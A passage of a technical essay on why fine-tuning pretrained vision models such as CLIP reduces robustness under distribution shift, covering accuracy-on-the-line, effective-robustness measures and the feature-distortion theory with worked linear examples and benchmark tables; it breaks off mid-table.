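On the original test set, A scores 60%, B 70% and C 80%. On the shifted set they score 45%, 54% and 63%. The three points lie on a straight line because each step up in accuracy adds one more group of images, and the shift shrinks the medium and hard groups by the same factor.

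Model D also scores 70% on the original test set (54 points from the easy group, 3 each from medium and hard, and 10 from the hardest). If it solves the same share of each group after the shift, it scores 64.4%, while the line predicts 54%. D is robust because it solves some of the images that become more common. The dominance probability for D and C is 10%, since C gets 20% of the original images wrong and D solves half of those. It is zero for any two of the standard models.

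Real ImageNet models are close to this ideal ordering. Mania and Sra examined 66 of them and found that every dominance probability was below 9%, and 76% of them were below 5%. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% made their mistakes independently, the dominance probability would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

Models can be similar and still not fall on a line. Mania and Sra describe three perfectly ordered models, each solving every image that the weaker ones solve, that score 60%, 70% and 80% on one distribution and 50%, 90% and 90% on another, because almost all the additional images on the second distribution are ones that the middle model can solve. They therefore also require the shift to be moderate, meaning that when images are grouped by which models solve them, each group's share must not change too much. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, every group's share stayed between about 0.7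 and 1.4 times its original size, to within less than a percentage point.

With a shift of that size and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle model of an ordered set can miss the line through the other two by at most 5.5 points. If the models make mistakes independently, it can miss by 16 points. None of the real models misses the best curve by more than about one point, which is a closer fit than the bound requires. Mania and Sra left open why different networks end up classifying the same images correctly.

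*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) derives the trend in another way, from a simple problem with two classes. Each class is a cloud of normally distributed points, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the push hardly affects accuracy. This leaves

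Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy).

The probit, Φ⁻¹, stretches the ends of the accuracy scale much as the logit does, so the result is again linear on a transformed scale. This linear relationship holds for any linear classifier whose weights depend only on the training data and are therefore independent of Δ. Pretraining on web images plausibly breaks that condition, because the web is full of drawings and the weights can therefore contain information about how drawings differ from photographs. Fine-tuning on photographs would then gradually remove that information or make the model stop using it.

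In both explanations, the trend is specific to a particular family of models. *Monotonic Risk Relations under Distribution Shifts* reaches a similar result for a broad class of estimators. As training settings vary, estimators that perform better in-distribution also perform better under shift, but different classes of estimators follow different curves. A model pretrained on other data does not have to lie on the ImageNet curve.

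### Robust models solve different images

Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP's predictions differed from those of earlier models. Andreassen and colleagues tested this by comparing the standard ImageNet models with four others: a small zero-shot CLIP model, the same model with a trained head, a BiT model at its peak effective robustness, and that BiT model at the end of fine-tuning.

Zero-shot CLIP and the BiT model at its peak had higher dominance probabilities than any of the standard models. By the end of fine-tuning, the BiT model's dominance probabilities were similar to those of the standard models, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had fallen to about one percentage point. The other condition, a moderate shift, held throughout, with 99.8% of the groups of images staying within Mania and Sra's bounds. The robust models therefore leave the line because they classify different images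 correctly than the standard models do, and fine-tuning makes their answers more like those of the standard models.

CLIP with a trained head complicates this account because it had almost no effective robustness, even though its dominance probabilities remained higher than those of the standard models. Unusual predictions allow a model to depart from the line but do not guarantee that it will. In the made-up example, model D would fall below the line if its unusual successes were on images that became rarer after the shift.

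Some of the unusual successes are on images that every standard model misclassified. These make up 4.8% of ImageNet's test images, or about 2,400 pictures. The BiT model classified 237 of them correctly, or 10%, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that pretraining on larger and more varied data changes which images are hard for a network.

The 237 images make up only 0.5% of the test set and belong to 198 classes, with at most three from any class. The researchers looked through them and found no pattern. Some of the images may have two defensible labels, and a model with different tendencies happens to predict the official one. The images are good evidence that the model's predictions differ, but they do not show which skill makes it robust.

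### Is the loss a case of forgetting?

Fine-tuning may lower robustness because it makes the network forget what it learned in pretraining. Neural networks that learn two tasks in sequence often get much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is a replay buffer, which mixes examples from the first task into training on the second. If forgetting causes the loss of robustness, replaying pretraining examples during fine-tuning should preserve robustness.

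Andreassen and colleagues tested replay on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With replay, the model still scored 63% on ImageNet at the end of fine-tuning. But its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 still faded, even with 100 batches of ImageNet images for each batch of CIFAR-10.

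They also tried keeping the pretrained ImageNet head. It can classify CIFAR-10 images without being replaced because each CIFAR-10 class corresponds to a group of ImageNet classes (several breeds of dog count as "dog", for example). Starting from that head did not help, with or without replay. They then added a penalty for moving the head's weights away from their pretrained values. A small penalty did not help, and a large one prevented the model from reaching high accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gradually removing the easy training images did not help either, although hard images had raised effective robustness earlier.

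With replay, the network largely kept its ability to classify ImageNet images, so forgetting, in the sense of losing that ability, cannot be the main reason it became less robust on CIFAR-10. But the network had separate heads for the two datasets, so the ImageNet head could continue to use general features while the CIFAR-10 head learned to rely on whatever worked best for CIFAR-10 images.

The BiT runs are stronger evidence because only the head changed. The feature extractors were frozen, so they could not lose anything learned in pretraining, yet the advantage on ImageNetV2 disappeared, as it did in the linear probing of CLIP.

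The failure of these remedies is only limited evidence. The replay test used one small network, an ImageNet-trained starting point and a mild shift. Replaying captioned web images while fine-tuning CLIP would be a different experiment, because those images include the kinds of drawings and unusual photographs on which CLIP loses accuracy when fine-tuned.

### CLIP's robustness comes from its training images

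Unlike ordinary classifiers, CLIP learned from captions, and users can choose its text prompts. It was also trained on far more images, on a different mixture of images and with a different loss. Any of these differences might explain its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested them separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images alone as the explanation.

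To isolate the effect of captions, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained CLIP-style models on the images with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend. Starting the CLIP-style models from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder improved their accuracy but added no effective robustness.

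They also ran the reverse test, keeping the web images and removing nearly all the language. They pretrained a network on the 15 million YFCC photographs without captions, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

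Contrastive losses like CLIP's gave little or no robustness to models pretrained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images.

A BiT result from Andreassen and colleagues is consistent with this. They used a JFT-trained classifier on ImageNet without fine-tuning, by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower than that of the best zero-shot CLIP model, but it had the same effective robustness, even though it was never trained on captions. If the mixture of training images makes a model robust, it is less surprising that further training on ImageNet alone reduces that robustness.

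### How good is the yardstick?

Effective robustness, which the argument has relied on so far, has several weaknesses as a measure. One is that a model can gain effective robustness by becoming worse. If a model exactly on the trend scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.8% on ImageNetV2, replacing half of its answers with random guesses lowers those scores to about 40% and 34%. The trend predicts 30% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 40% on ImageNet, so the degraded model has almost 5 points of effective robustness.

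Fang and colleagues found this effect when they tried over a hundred combinations of prompts and class names with one CLIP model, including templates made of random words. Some combinations raised the model's effective robustness, but only by lowering its accuracy, just as mixing in random answers would. Comparing effective robustness is therefore most informative between models of similar in-distribution accuracy, and fine-tuning usually changes that accuracy substantially.

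The choice of in-distribution test set is another difficulty, as Shi and colleagues showed with ImageNet and YFCC models. They also compared ImageNet models with models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and predicted shifted accuracy from accuracy on both sources:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b),

where x is accuracy on ImageNet, y is accuracy on a test set made from LAION, and the other symbols on the right are fitted constants. On a plot, this replaces the line with a plane.

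The LAION models had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only reference, and zero with both references. The plane also predicted much better, with the share of variation explained on ImageNet-R rising from 0.22 to 0.98. This suggests that LAION-trained models do well on renditions because they are good at web images in general, not because they have additional robustness.

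This fits well with Fang and colleagues' finding that the training images are responsible. The advantage is still just as useful to someone who wants to classify drawings, since the model's accuracy on drawings doesn't depend on which baseline a researcher subtracts from it.

Fine-tuning also appears less harmful when effective robustness is measured with two references instead of one. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned some of their own LAION-trained models on ImageNet. With ImageNet as the only reference, these models' average effective robustness was −1.3 points, compared with roughly +6 for the LAION models before fine-tuning. With both ImageNet and LAION as references, it was +2.0, so the apparent loss disappeared. This is probably because fine-tuning lowered accuracy on LAION's images, which the plane accounts for. The evidence is weak, however, because the plane fitted the fine-tuned models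 poorly and underestimated their accuracy on sketches by 7.5 points. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the calculation exactly for the original CLIP, since it requires a test set drawn from CLIP's private training data.

The definition of robustness can even determine whether it appears to rise or fall. Ponnock trained small vision transformers from random weights while making them copy a pretrained network's attention maps, which record which parts of an image the network combines with which. The runs stopped at different epochs. Ponnock first measured robustness as accuracy on shifted data divided by in-distribution accuracy. Across 15 runs, this ratio rose with the number of epochs, with a correlation of 0.98.

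Ponnock then recalculated the same models' robustness using Taori and colleagues' definition, distance from a fitted trend. The correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which baseline models were used to fit the trend. Accuracy on shifted data had risen with longer training, but by less than the trend predicted. The fit was too uncertain to give precise values because there were only 24 models, with in-distribution accuracies from about 82% to 89%, but the correlation was negative for every usable choice of baseline.

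The measure fails when every model is nearly perfect on the in-distribution test. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 frozen feature extractors on images of white blood cells. They trained a head on images from one source and tested it on images from other laboratories and scanners. All 15 had macro-F1 scores between 0.98 and 0.997 in distribution, but their scores fell by 34% to 72% on the new sources.

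Fitting a trend line requires models with a range of in-distribution accuracies. All 15 models here scored near the top of the scale, so tiny differences between them determine the slope, and a model's distance from the line (its effective robustness) mostly repeats its ranking on the shifted data. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore found effective robustness uninformative here and compared the rankings directly. The model that ranked first in distribution came tenth on the source with the largest shift, where it scored 0.55 and the best model scored 0.70. They advise developers to choose a model by testing it on labelled images from several representative sources.

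## How can fine-tuning damage features that were already good?

Full fine-tuning of the large CLIP model scored 4.0 points lower than linear probing on the shifted test sets, although both started from the same pretrained features. Linear probing leaves those features unchanged, so the additional loss must involve how full fine-tuning changes them. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues proposed a mechanism they call feature distortion. In their account, fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data more than it changes those of other inputs, and it fits a single head to the changed features. The head then works poorly on the other inputs. They proved that this happens in a simple network.

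### The linear model

In this network an input x is a list of d numbers. The feature extractor is a matrix B with k rows, which turns x into k features, Bx. The head v is a list of k weights, and the output is

f(x) = vᵀBx.

The task is regression, so the network outputs a number. Both layers are linear, so together they compute the same outputs as a single layer with d weights, w = Bᵀv. The single layer would learn differently, though, because training the two-layer network updates v and B separately.

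The correct outputs come from a network of the same form, y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x, with true weights w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆. This rule holds for both in-distribution and shifted inputs, so one head on good features can give correct outputs for both. Pretraining provides a feature extractor B₀ close to B⋆.

The training inputs do not cover every direction in which inputs can vary. Their weighted sums form a subspace S with m dimensions, fewer than the d dimensions of the input space. Kumar and colleagues give d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100 as example sizes. Suppose every training picture is grey. Each pixel then has equal red and green values, so the training data contain no information about how the output should respond to a difference between red and green. That difference is a direction perpendicular to S, and colour pictures vary along it.

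Training minimises the squared error over the training examples,

L(v, B) = Σᵢ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ)²,

by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Many combinations of v and B fit the training data perfectly, and they disagree about inputs outside S. Which of them training reaches depends on where it starts.

### Features change only in directions that the training data cover

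Let rᵢ = vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ be the error on training example i. The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature extractor is

∇_B L = 2 Σᵢ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ.

Every term ends in a training input. Now take a direction u that is perpendicular to all of them, so that xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i. Multiplying the gradient by u gives

∇_B L · u = 2 Σᵢ rᵢ v (xᵢᵀu) = 0.

Training therefore never changes Bu, the features of u. In the example of the grey pictures, the features respond to a red-green difference just as they did after pretraining, however long training lasts. This is also true of ordinary gradient descent, since each step only adds a multiple of the same gradient.

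The output for u is vᵀB₀u, so it still changes when the head v changes. Fine-tuning trains the head only on inputs in S, whose features are changing too.

### The head and the features move together

Gradient flow moves the two layers at these rates:

dv/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ Bxᵢ

dB/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

The product rule then gives the rates of change of vvᵀ and BBᵀ. Both come out as

−2 Σᵢ rᵢ (Bxᵢvᵀ + v xᵢᵀBᵀ),

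so their difference, vvᵀ − BBᵀ, stays constant throughout training. Researchers call this the balancedness invariant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved it for any two consecutive layers with no nonlinear step between them.

With a single feature, B is one row of weights b, and the invariant is v² − ‖b‖². If the head grows, the feature weights must grow too. A head that starts at zero has to grow before the network can produce a nonzero output. The feature weights can grow only in directions inside S, so they become too large there relative to the weights in other directions.

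### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the model has a single feature with weights b = (b₁, b₂). The true weights are (0.6, 0.8), and pretraining has found them exactly, so b starts there. The correct head is then v = 1, but v starts at 0. There is one training example, the input (1, 0) with label 0.6.

1. The output for the training input is v·b₁, so the loss is (v·b₁ − 0.6)². It does not contain b₂, which therefore stays at 0.8.
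2. Because b₂ is constant, the invariant reduces to v² − b₁². It starts at 0² − 0.6² = −0.36 and keeps that value.
3. Training ends when the network fits the label, v·b₁ = 0.6, which means v = 0.6 / b₁.
4. Putting this into the invariant gives 0.36 / b₁² − b₁² = −0.36. With s = b₁², that becomes s² − 0.36s − 0.36 = 0.
5. The positive solution is s = (0.36 + √(0.1296 + 1.44)) / 2 = (0.36 + 1.2528) / 2 = 0.8064.
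6. Hence b₁ = √0.8064 = 0.898 and v = 0.6 / 0.898 = 0.668. As a check, 0.668² − 0.898² = 0.446 − 0.806 = −0.36.
7. For the input (0, 1), the output is v·b₂ = 0.668 × 0.8 = 0.53. The correct value is 0.8.

Linear probing keeps b at (0.6, 0.8) and solves v × 0.6 = 0.6, so v = 1. Its output at (0, 1) is 0.8, which is exactly right. Both methods fit the training example perfectly, so a developer couldn't determine which is better from the training data.

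The invariant also gives the whole path that fine-tuning takes:

| Head v | Feature weight b₁ | Output at (1, 0), correct value 0.6 | Output at (0, 1), correct value 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.721 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.849 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 0.668 | 0.898 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The feature weight b₁ was correct at the start, and training made it 50% too large. The head needed to grow to 1, but the inflated b₁ compensated for a smaller head, so the training error reached zero when the head was only at 0.668. That is too small for the second coordinate, where b₂ did not grow.

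The fine-tuned network gives the second coordinate too little weight relative to the first, so it can get the sign of an output wrong as well as its size. A classifier that uses only the sign might be unaffected by an output of 0.53 instead of 0.8, but a wrong sign changes the predicted class. For the input (1, −0.9), the correct output is 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12, while the fine-tuned network gives 0.6 − 0.48 = +0.12. Fine-tuning would therefore misclassify this input, which linear probing would classify correctly.

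In real training, the invariant drifts because each step has a finite size. In this example, a step with learning rate η multiplies v² − b₁² by 1 − 4η²r², where r is the current training error. With η = 0.1, the first step changes v² − b₁² from −0.36 to −0.355, and the final output at (0, 1) is 0.54 instead of 0.53. For the more general problem of factorising a matrix into two smaller ones, Du and colleagues proved that the imbalance stays small if the step size shrinks fast enough.

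### A lower bound on the shifted error

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues extends the example to any number of inputs and features. Let L_shift(t) be the mean squared error on shifted data after fine-tuning for time t. Then, for every t,

√L_shift(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ C · (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ² / ‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

C is a fixed positive constant. The published formula omits it, but the proof requires it. The other symbols represent properties of the task, the data and the starting point.

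The head alignment error φ measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the correct one:

φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|.

The bound grows with φ, because a head that has further to move drags the features further with it. In the two-dimensional example, other starting heads lead to these results:

| Starting head | φ² | Final head | Final b₁ | Output at (0, 1), correct value 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
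| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.93 | 0.31 | 1.55 |

A head that starts too large damages the features in the other direction, by shrinking b₁. Random starting heads do not avoid the problem, since Kumar and colleagues proved that φ is unlikely to be small when the head's weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, whatever the variance. A small φ makes the bound weak but does not guarantee a small error. The squares in the definition remove the head's sign, so φ is also zero for a starting head of −1, and fine-tuning from there ends with an output of −0.8 at (0, 1), which is worse than any row of the table.

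The angle θ describes how the pretrained features lie relative to the training data. The rows of B₀ span the input directions to which the features respond. The unit vector in this span that lies closest to S has a component of length cos θ outside S. In the example, the feature direction is (0.6, 0.8) and S is the horizontal axis, so cos θ = 0.8. If the feature direction were (1, 0), cos θ would be zero, and fine-tuning would only rescale the feature and end with the same predictions as linear probing. Such exact alignment is unlikely in practice, since any randomness in the data or in pretraining breaks it.

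The feature error ε is an upper limit on the distance between B₀ and B⋆, after the best possible rotation. Surprisingly, it enters with a minus sign, so worse features give a weaker bound. The reason is that errors in the pretrained features and changes made by fine-tuning can cancel. Three different starting features in the two-dimensional example show this, each with a head that starts at 0:

| Pretrained feature | Linear probing at (0, 1) | Fine-tuning at (0, 1) |
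|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), perfect | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 2.06 | 0.72 |

The correct value at (0, 1) is again 0.8. Probing is still the better method from the feature (0.8, 0.6). But the feature (0.28, 0.96) responds too weakly to the training input, so probing must scale it up by a factor of 2.14, which makes the prediction at (0, 1) far too high. Fine-tuning instead increases the weak coordinate and predicts a value close to 0.8. Kumar and colleagues consider such a cancellation very unlikely in general, but their proof cannot rule it out.

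Finally, Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the shifted inputs. Its smallest singular value, σ_min(Σ), measures how much those inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. If they all stayed inside S, σ_min(Σ) would be zero and the theorem would give no guarantee.

For the two-dimensional example with perfect features and Σ equal to the identity matrix, setting C = 1 gives a bound of 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. The actual root error at the end of fine-tuning is 0.27. (The theorem formally requires at least one more input dimension, but adding a third coordinate with zero weight changes none of these numbers.)

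The bound is much weaker in high dimensions. With the example sizes that Kumar and colleagues mention and a randomly oriented S, cos θ is roughly (√5,000 − √100) / √10,000 = 0.61, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dividing by √k = 10 and by 4 gives about 0.015, assuming true weights of length one and a head that starts at zero. The guarantee disappears once ε exceeds about 0.015, though ε can be as large as 2. So the theorem proves that nearly perfect features suffer a loss, but it doesn't predict how large the loss is in a real network.

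### Why no point on the path is right everywhere

The proof assumes that the fine-tuned network has a very small error on shifted data at some time t and derives a contradiction. For simplicity, let the pretrained features be perfect.

1. Outside S, the features are still the pretrained ones. To be right there, the head v(t) must be close to v⋆. The condition cos θ > 0 matters at this point, because it ensures that inputs outside S can produce every combination of the k features and so test every part of the head.
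2. The head started far from v⋆, so (vᵀv⋆)² has changed by about φ². Multiplying the invariant by v⋆ on both sides shows that ‖Bᵀv⋆‖² must have changed by the same amount.
3. But if the head is close to v⋆ and the network's predictions are right, then B(t)ᵀv⋆ is close to w⋆. It was equal to w⋆ before training, so ‖Bᵀv⋆‖² cannot have changed much.

The last two steps contradict each other unless φ is small. In the two-dimensional example, the invariant v² − b₁² − b₂² equals −1, so when the head v is 1, the squares of the feature weights must sum to 2, but the squares of the correct weights sum to 1. At v = 1 the network would be right at (0, 1), but b₁ would be √1.36 ≈ 1.17, so the output at (1, 0) would be 1.17 instead of 0.6.

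This is also why early stopping cannot prevent the damage in the model. Developers often stop training when accuracy on held-out examples begins to fall, to limit overfitting. That works if training passes through a good solution and then leaves it. Here the invariant confines training to a path that never reaches the good solution, so even a developer who could measure the shifted error would never see it reach zero. In the two-dimensional example, stopping early makes both outputs worse, because both improve until training ends. The shifted error falls throughout fine-tuning but still ends above that of linear probing.

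### When probing wins and when fine-tuning wins

A lower bound for fine-tuning does not by itself show that linear probing is better. Kumar and colleagues therefore also derived an upper bound for probing. Its loss has a single lowest point, which training finds from any starting head, and the resulting root error on shifted data is at most proportional to

ε · ‖w⋆‖ / cos²θ_S,

where θ_S is the largest angle between the feature directions and S itself. The bound is large if the features respond to some direction that the training data barely cover, because the data then say little about how the head should weigh it. This is what went wrong with the feature (0.28, 0.96).

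Theorem 3.5 compares the two bounds. It assumes that the in-distribution data fill S, that the training set contains at least m examples, and that cos θ and cos θ_S are not zero for the ideal features. Then, as B₀ approaches B⋆,

(shifted error of linear probing) / (lowest shifted error of fine-tuning at any time) → 0,

with probability approaching one over the random training data and starting head. Probing's error vanishes along with ε, while fine-tuning's stays above a positive value. For normally distributed inputs, Kumar and colleagues also calculated how good the features must be for probing to win. The permitted ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so the requirement becomes stricter as the number of features grows.

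In-distribution, however, fine-tuning has a lower error than linear probing if the pretrained features are imperfect, again apart from special alignments (Proposition 3.6). If fine-tuning converges to a local minimum of this loss, that minimum is also global, so the training error is zero. Because the training examples span S, the network's output is then correct for every in-distribution input. Linear probing usually leaves some error because it can only reweight the imperfect features.

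Suppose the pretrained feature is (0.8, 0.6) and the two training examples are (1, 0) with label 0.6 and (0, 1) with label 0.8. The best head for this feature is 0.96, which gives outputs of 0.77 and 0.58. Fine-tuning can turn the feature towards (0.6, 0.8) and fit both labels.

Fine-tuning can change features inside S, so it can correct them but also distort them relative to features outside S. The model therefore reproduces the pattern seen in CLIP, where full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on ImageNet but less accurate under distribution shift.

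### What the theory assumes

The argument depends on four conditions:

- The network is linear, and gradient flow trains it with squared error.
- The pretrained features are close to the best ones, for familiar and shifted inputs alike.
- Shifted inputs vary in directions that the training inputs do not cover.
- The head starts far from the correct one.

Parts of the argument also apply to real networks, which are nonlinear. Du and colleagues proved a weaker form of the invariant for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. For each unit, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. A unit's outgoing weights therefore still cannot grow unless its incoming weights grow too.

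The claim about uncovered directions needs more reinterpretation. A picture for the large CLIP model has 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values each, or about 339,000 numbers, and ImageNet has enough training pictures to leave few if any of those directions uncovered. Kumar and colleagues suggest applying the claim to the network's gradients instead. Near its starting point, a large network behaves approximately like a linear model that takes these gradients as inputs, with one dimension for each of the network's weights. The training data cover only a small part of that much larger space.

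Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, worked this approximation out for classifiers with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. For a short period of training with learning rate η, they write the change in the features of an input x as

η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

Here V₀ is the starting head, with one row of weights per class, and δᵢ is the difference between the correct label of training example i and the probabilities that the network assigns. The matrix K(x, xᵢ) describes how strongly an update on xᵢ affects the features of x. If the feature extractor is linear, K is zero whenever x is perpendicular to the training inputs, and the earlier result follows. In a deep network, K will rarely be exactly zero for two real pictures, so fine-tuning on photographs will usually change a sketch's features too,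 but less than a photograph's if K is smaller for the sketch.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) goes beyond this approximation. It studies a network that already has all but one of the features it needs and must learn the last one. In an experiment with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples, full fine-tuning distorted the known features from the start of training. The network fitted the training data almost perfectly but had a high test error.

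The experiment shows that fine-tuning can damage good features in a nonlinear network, but by a somewhat different mechanism, in which the network overfits a limited number of examples. Directions that the training inputs don't cover cannot be the cause here, because 4,000 random inputs cover all 500 dimensions. The test inputs also came from the same distribution as the training inputs.

Boursier and Flammarion found almost no distortion when the output weights learned much faster than the hidden ones. The two-dimensional example shows why. If the head's learning rate is K times that of the features, the conserved quantity becomes v²/K − b₁², so the head can grow with less growth in b₁. After fine-tuning from a zero head, the output at (0, 1) is 0.72 for K = 10 and 0.79 for K = 100, compared with 0.53 at equal rates. So the damage depends on the head and the features learning at similar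 speeds, as well as on where the head starts.

The relative size of the layers' initial weights also matters. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks in which each input coordinate has its own weights in both layers. There, smaller weights in the earlier layer before pretraining allowed the network to both reuse and refine its features during fine-tuning. The theory concerns error on new examples of the fine-tuning task, so it does not directly show whether smaller weights also help under distribution shift.

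### What changes with a zero-shot head

Zero-shot CLIP does not meet the condition that the starting head be badly aligned. Its caption vectors already classify most of ImageNet's test images correctly, and they come from a text encoder trained together with the features. φ is therefore probably small, and the theorem's lower bound may be close to zero or negative. Kumar and colleagues suggested the zero-shot classifier as a good starting head for CLIP.

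Yet Wortsman and colleagues started from this head, and full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on four of the five shifted sets. These losses do not contradict Theorem 3.3, because a lower bound near zero is compatible with any error, but the theorem cannot explain them. A badly aligned head is enough to cause distortion in the model, but the CLIP results suggest that accuracy under shift can fall in practice without one.

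Tomihari and Sato's formula suggests a possible reason. A good starting head makes the differences δᵢ smaller, so each update changes the features less, but the features stop changing only if every probability is exactly right. Zero-shot CLIP misclassified about a quarter of ImageNet's pictures, and even on those it classified correctly, greater confidence lowers the cross-entropy loss. Over 10 epochs, many small changes in the directions that ImageNet covers could add up to a substantial one.

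The other three conditions do not depend on the head. CLIP's features are good, at least on drawings and renditions, and those pictures differ from ImageNet's photographs in ways that the training data hardly cover. Fine-tuning that starts from the zero-shot model could therefore still change the features unevenly, although no theorem here establishes by how much.

The theory also doesn't explain all of the measured loss, because CLIP lost accuracy on renditions even under linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged. In the linear model, probing errs under shift only if the pretrained features are imperfect or the training data do not determine the head. Either could be true of CLIP, and ImageNet's photographs may involve only some of its features. The caption vectors had an advantage because CLIP learned them from drawings as well as photographs.

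## Does feature distortion explain what happens in real networks?

Kumar and colleagues tested their theory on ten distribution shifts. The theory predicts that linear probing will beat full fine-tuning under shift when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, and this held in most of their experiments. It also predicts that fine-tuning will move the features of in-distribution images further than those of shifted images. They did find this, but the difference was small, and later work on CLIP found the opposite.

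### Probing against fine-tuning on ten shifts

The team used CLIP's ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50 networks for the other tasks. Most of the ResNet-50s were pretrained with MoCo-v2, which learns from images without labels. Full fine-tuning began with a randomly initialized head. On the smaller datasets, the team tried six learning rates, used in-distribution accuracy to choose the rate and the stopping point, and averaged three runs. On ImageNet, they tried three learning rates with one run each.

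| Training data | Shifted test data | In distribution: fine-tuning | In distribution: probing | Shifted: fine-tuning | Shifted: probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another collection | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 | other subtypes of its 30 categories | 93.6 | 90.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | other subtypes of its 17 animals | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
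| DomainNet sketches | photographs, clip art, paintings | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average | | 85.1 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 66.2 |

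The in-distribution averages count each of the six training sets once. In Living-17, for example, a network learns the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, and the shifted test set contains brown bears and polar bears.

On average, fine-tuning was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing in distribution and 6.9 points less accurate under shift. It was more accurate on only two of the ten shifted test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. This agrees with the feature-distortion theory, because the shift in those two sets is small and features adapted to the training images still work.

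The results vary widely around the average. Probing led by 18 to 24 points on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and DomainNet, all with CLIP models, and by 3 to 6 points on the other five sets where it won. On DomainNet, fine-tuning also did worse on held-out sketches, the familiar images in this test, so the result isn't a trade-off between familiar and shifted images. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images was too small.

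They also tested the theory's prediction that probing beats fine-tuning under distribution shift only if the pretrained features are good. On Living-17, they replaced the MoCo-v2 network with an earlier MoCo-v1 network, which is 10% less accurate on ImageNet. The order reversed, with probing scoring 66% on the shifted test set and fine-tuning 71%.

### Other training recipes can reverse the result

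In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) ran a similar comparison on three sizes of CLIP vision transformer. They trained the models on ImageNet or on DomainNet's photographs, and tested them on four shifted sets for each training set. The table gives average accuracy on the shifted sets.

| Training data and model | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Fine-tuning from a zero head | Fine-tuning from the zero-shot head |
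|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, ViT-B/32 | 52.4 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 49.8 |
| DomainNet, ViT-B/16 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| DomainNet, ViT-L/14 | 66.3 | 55.9 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
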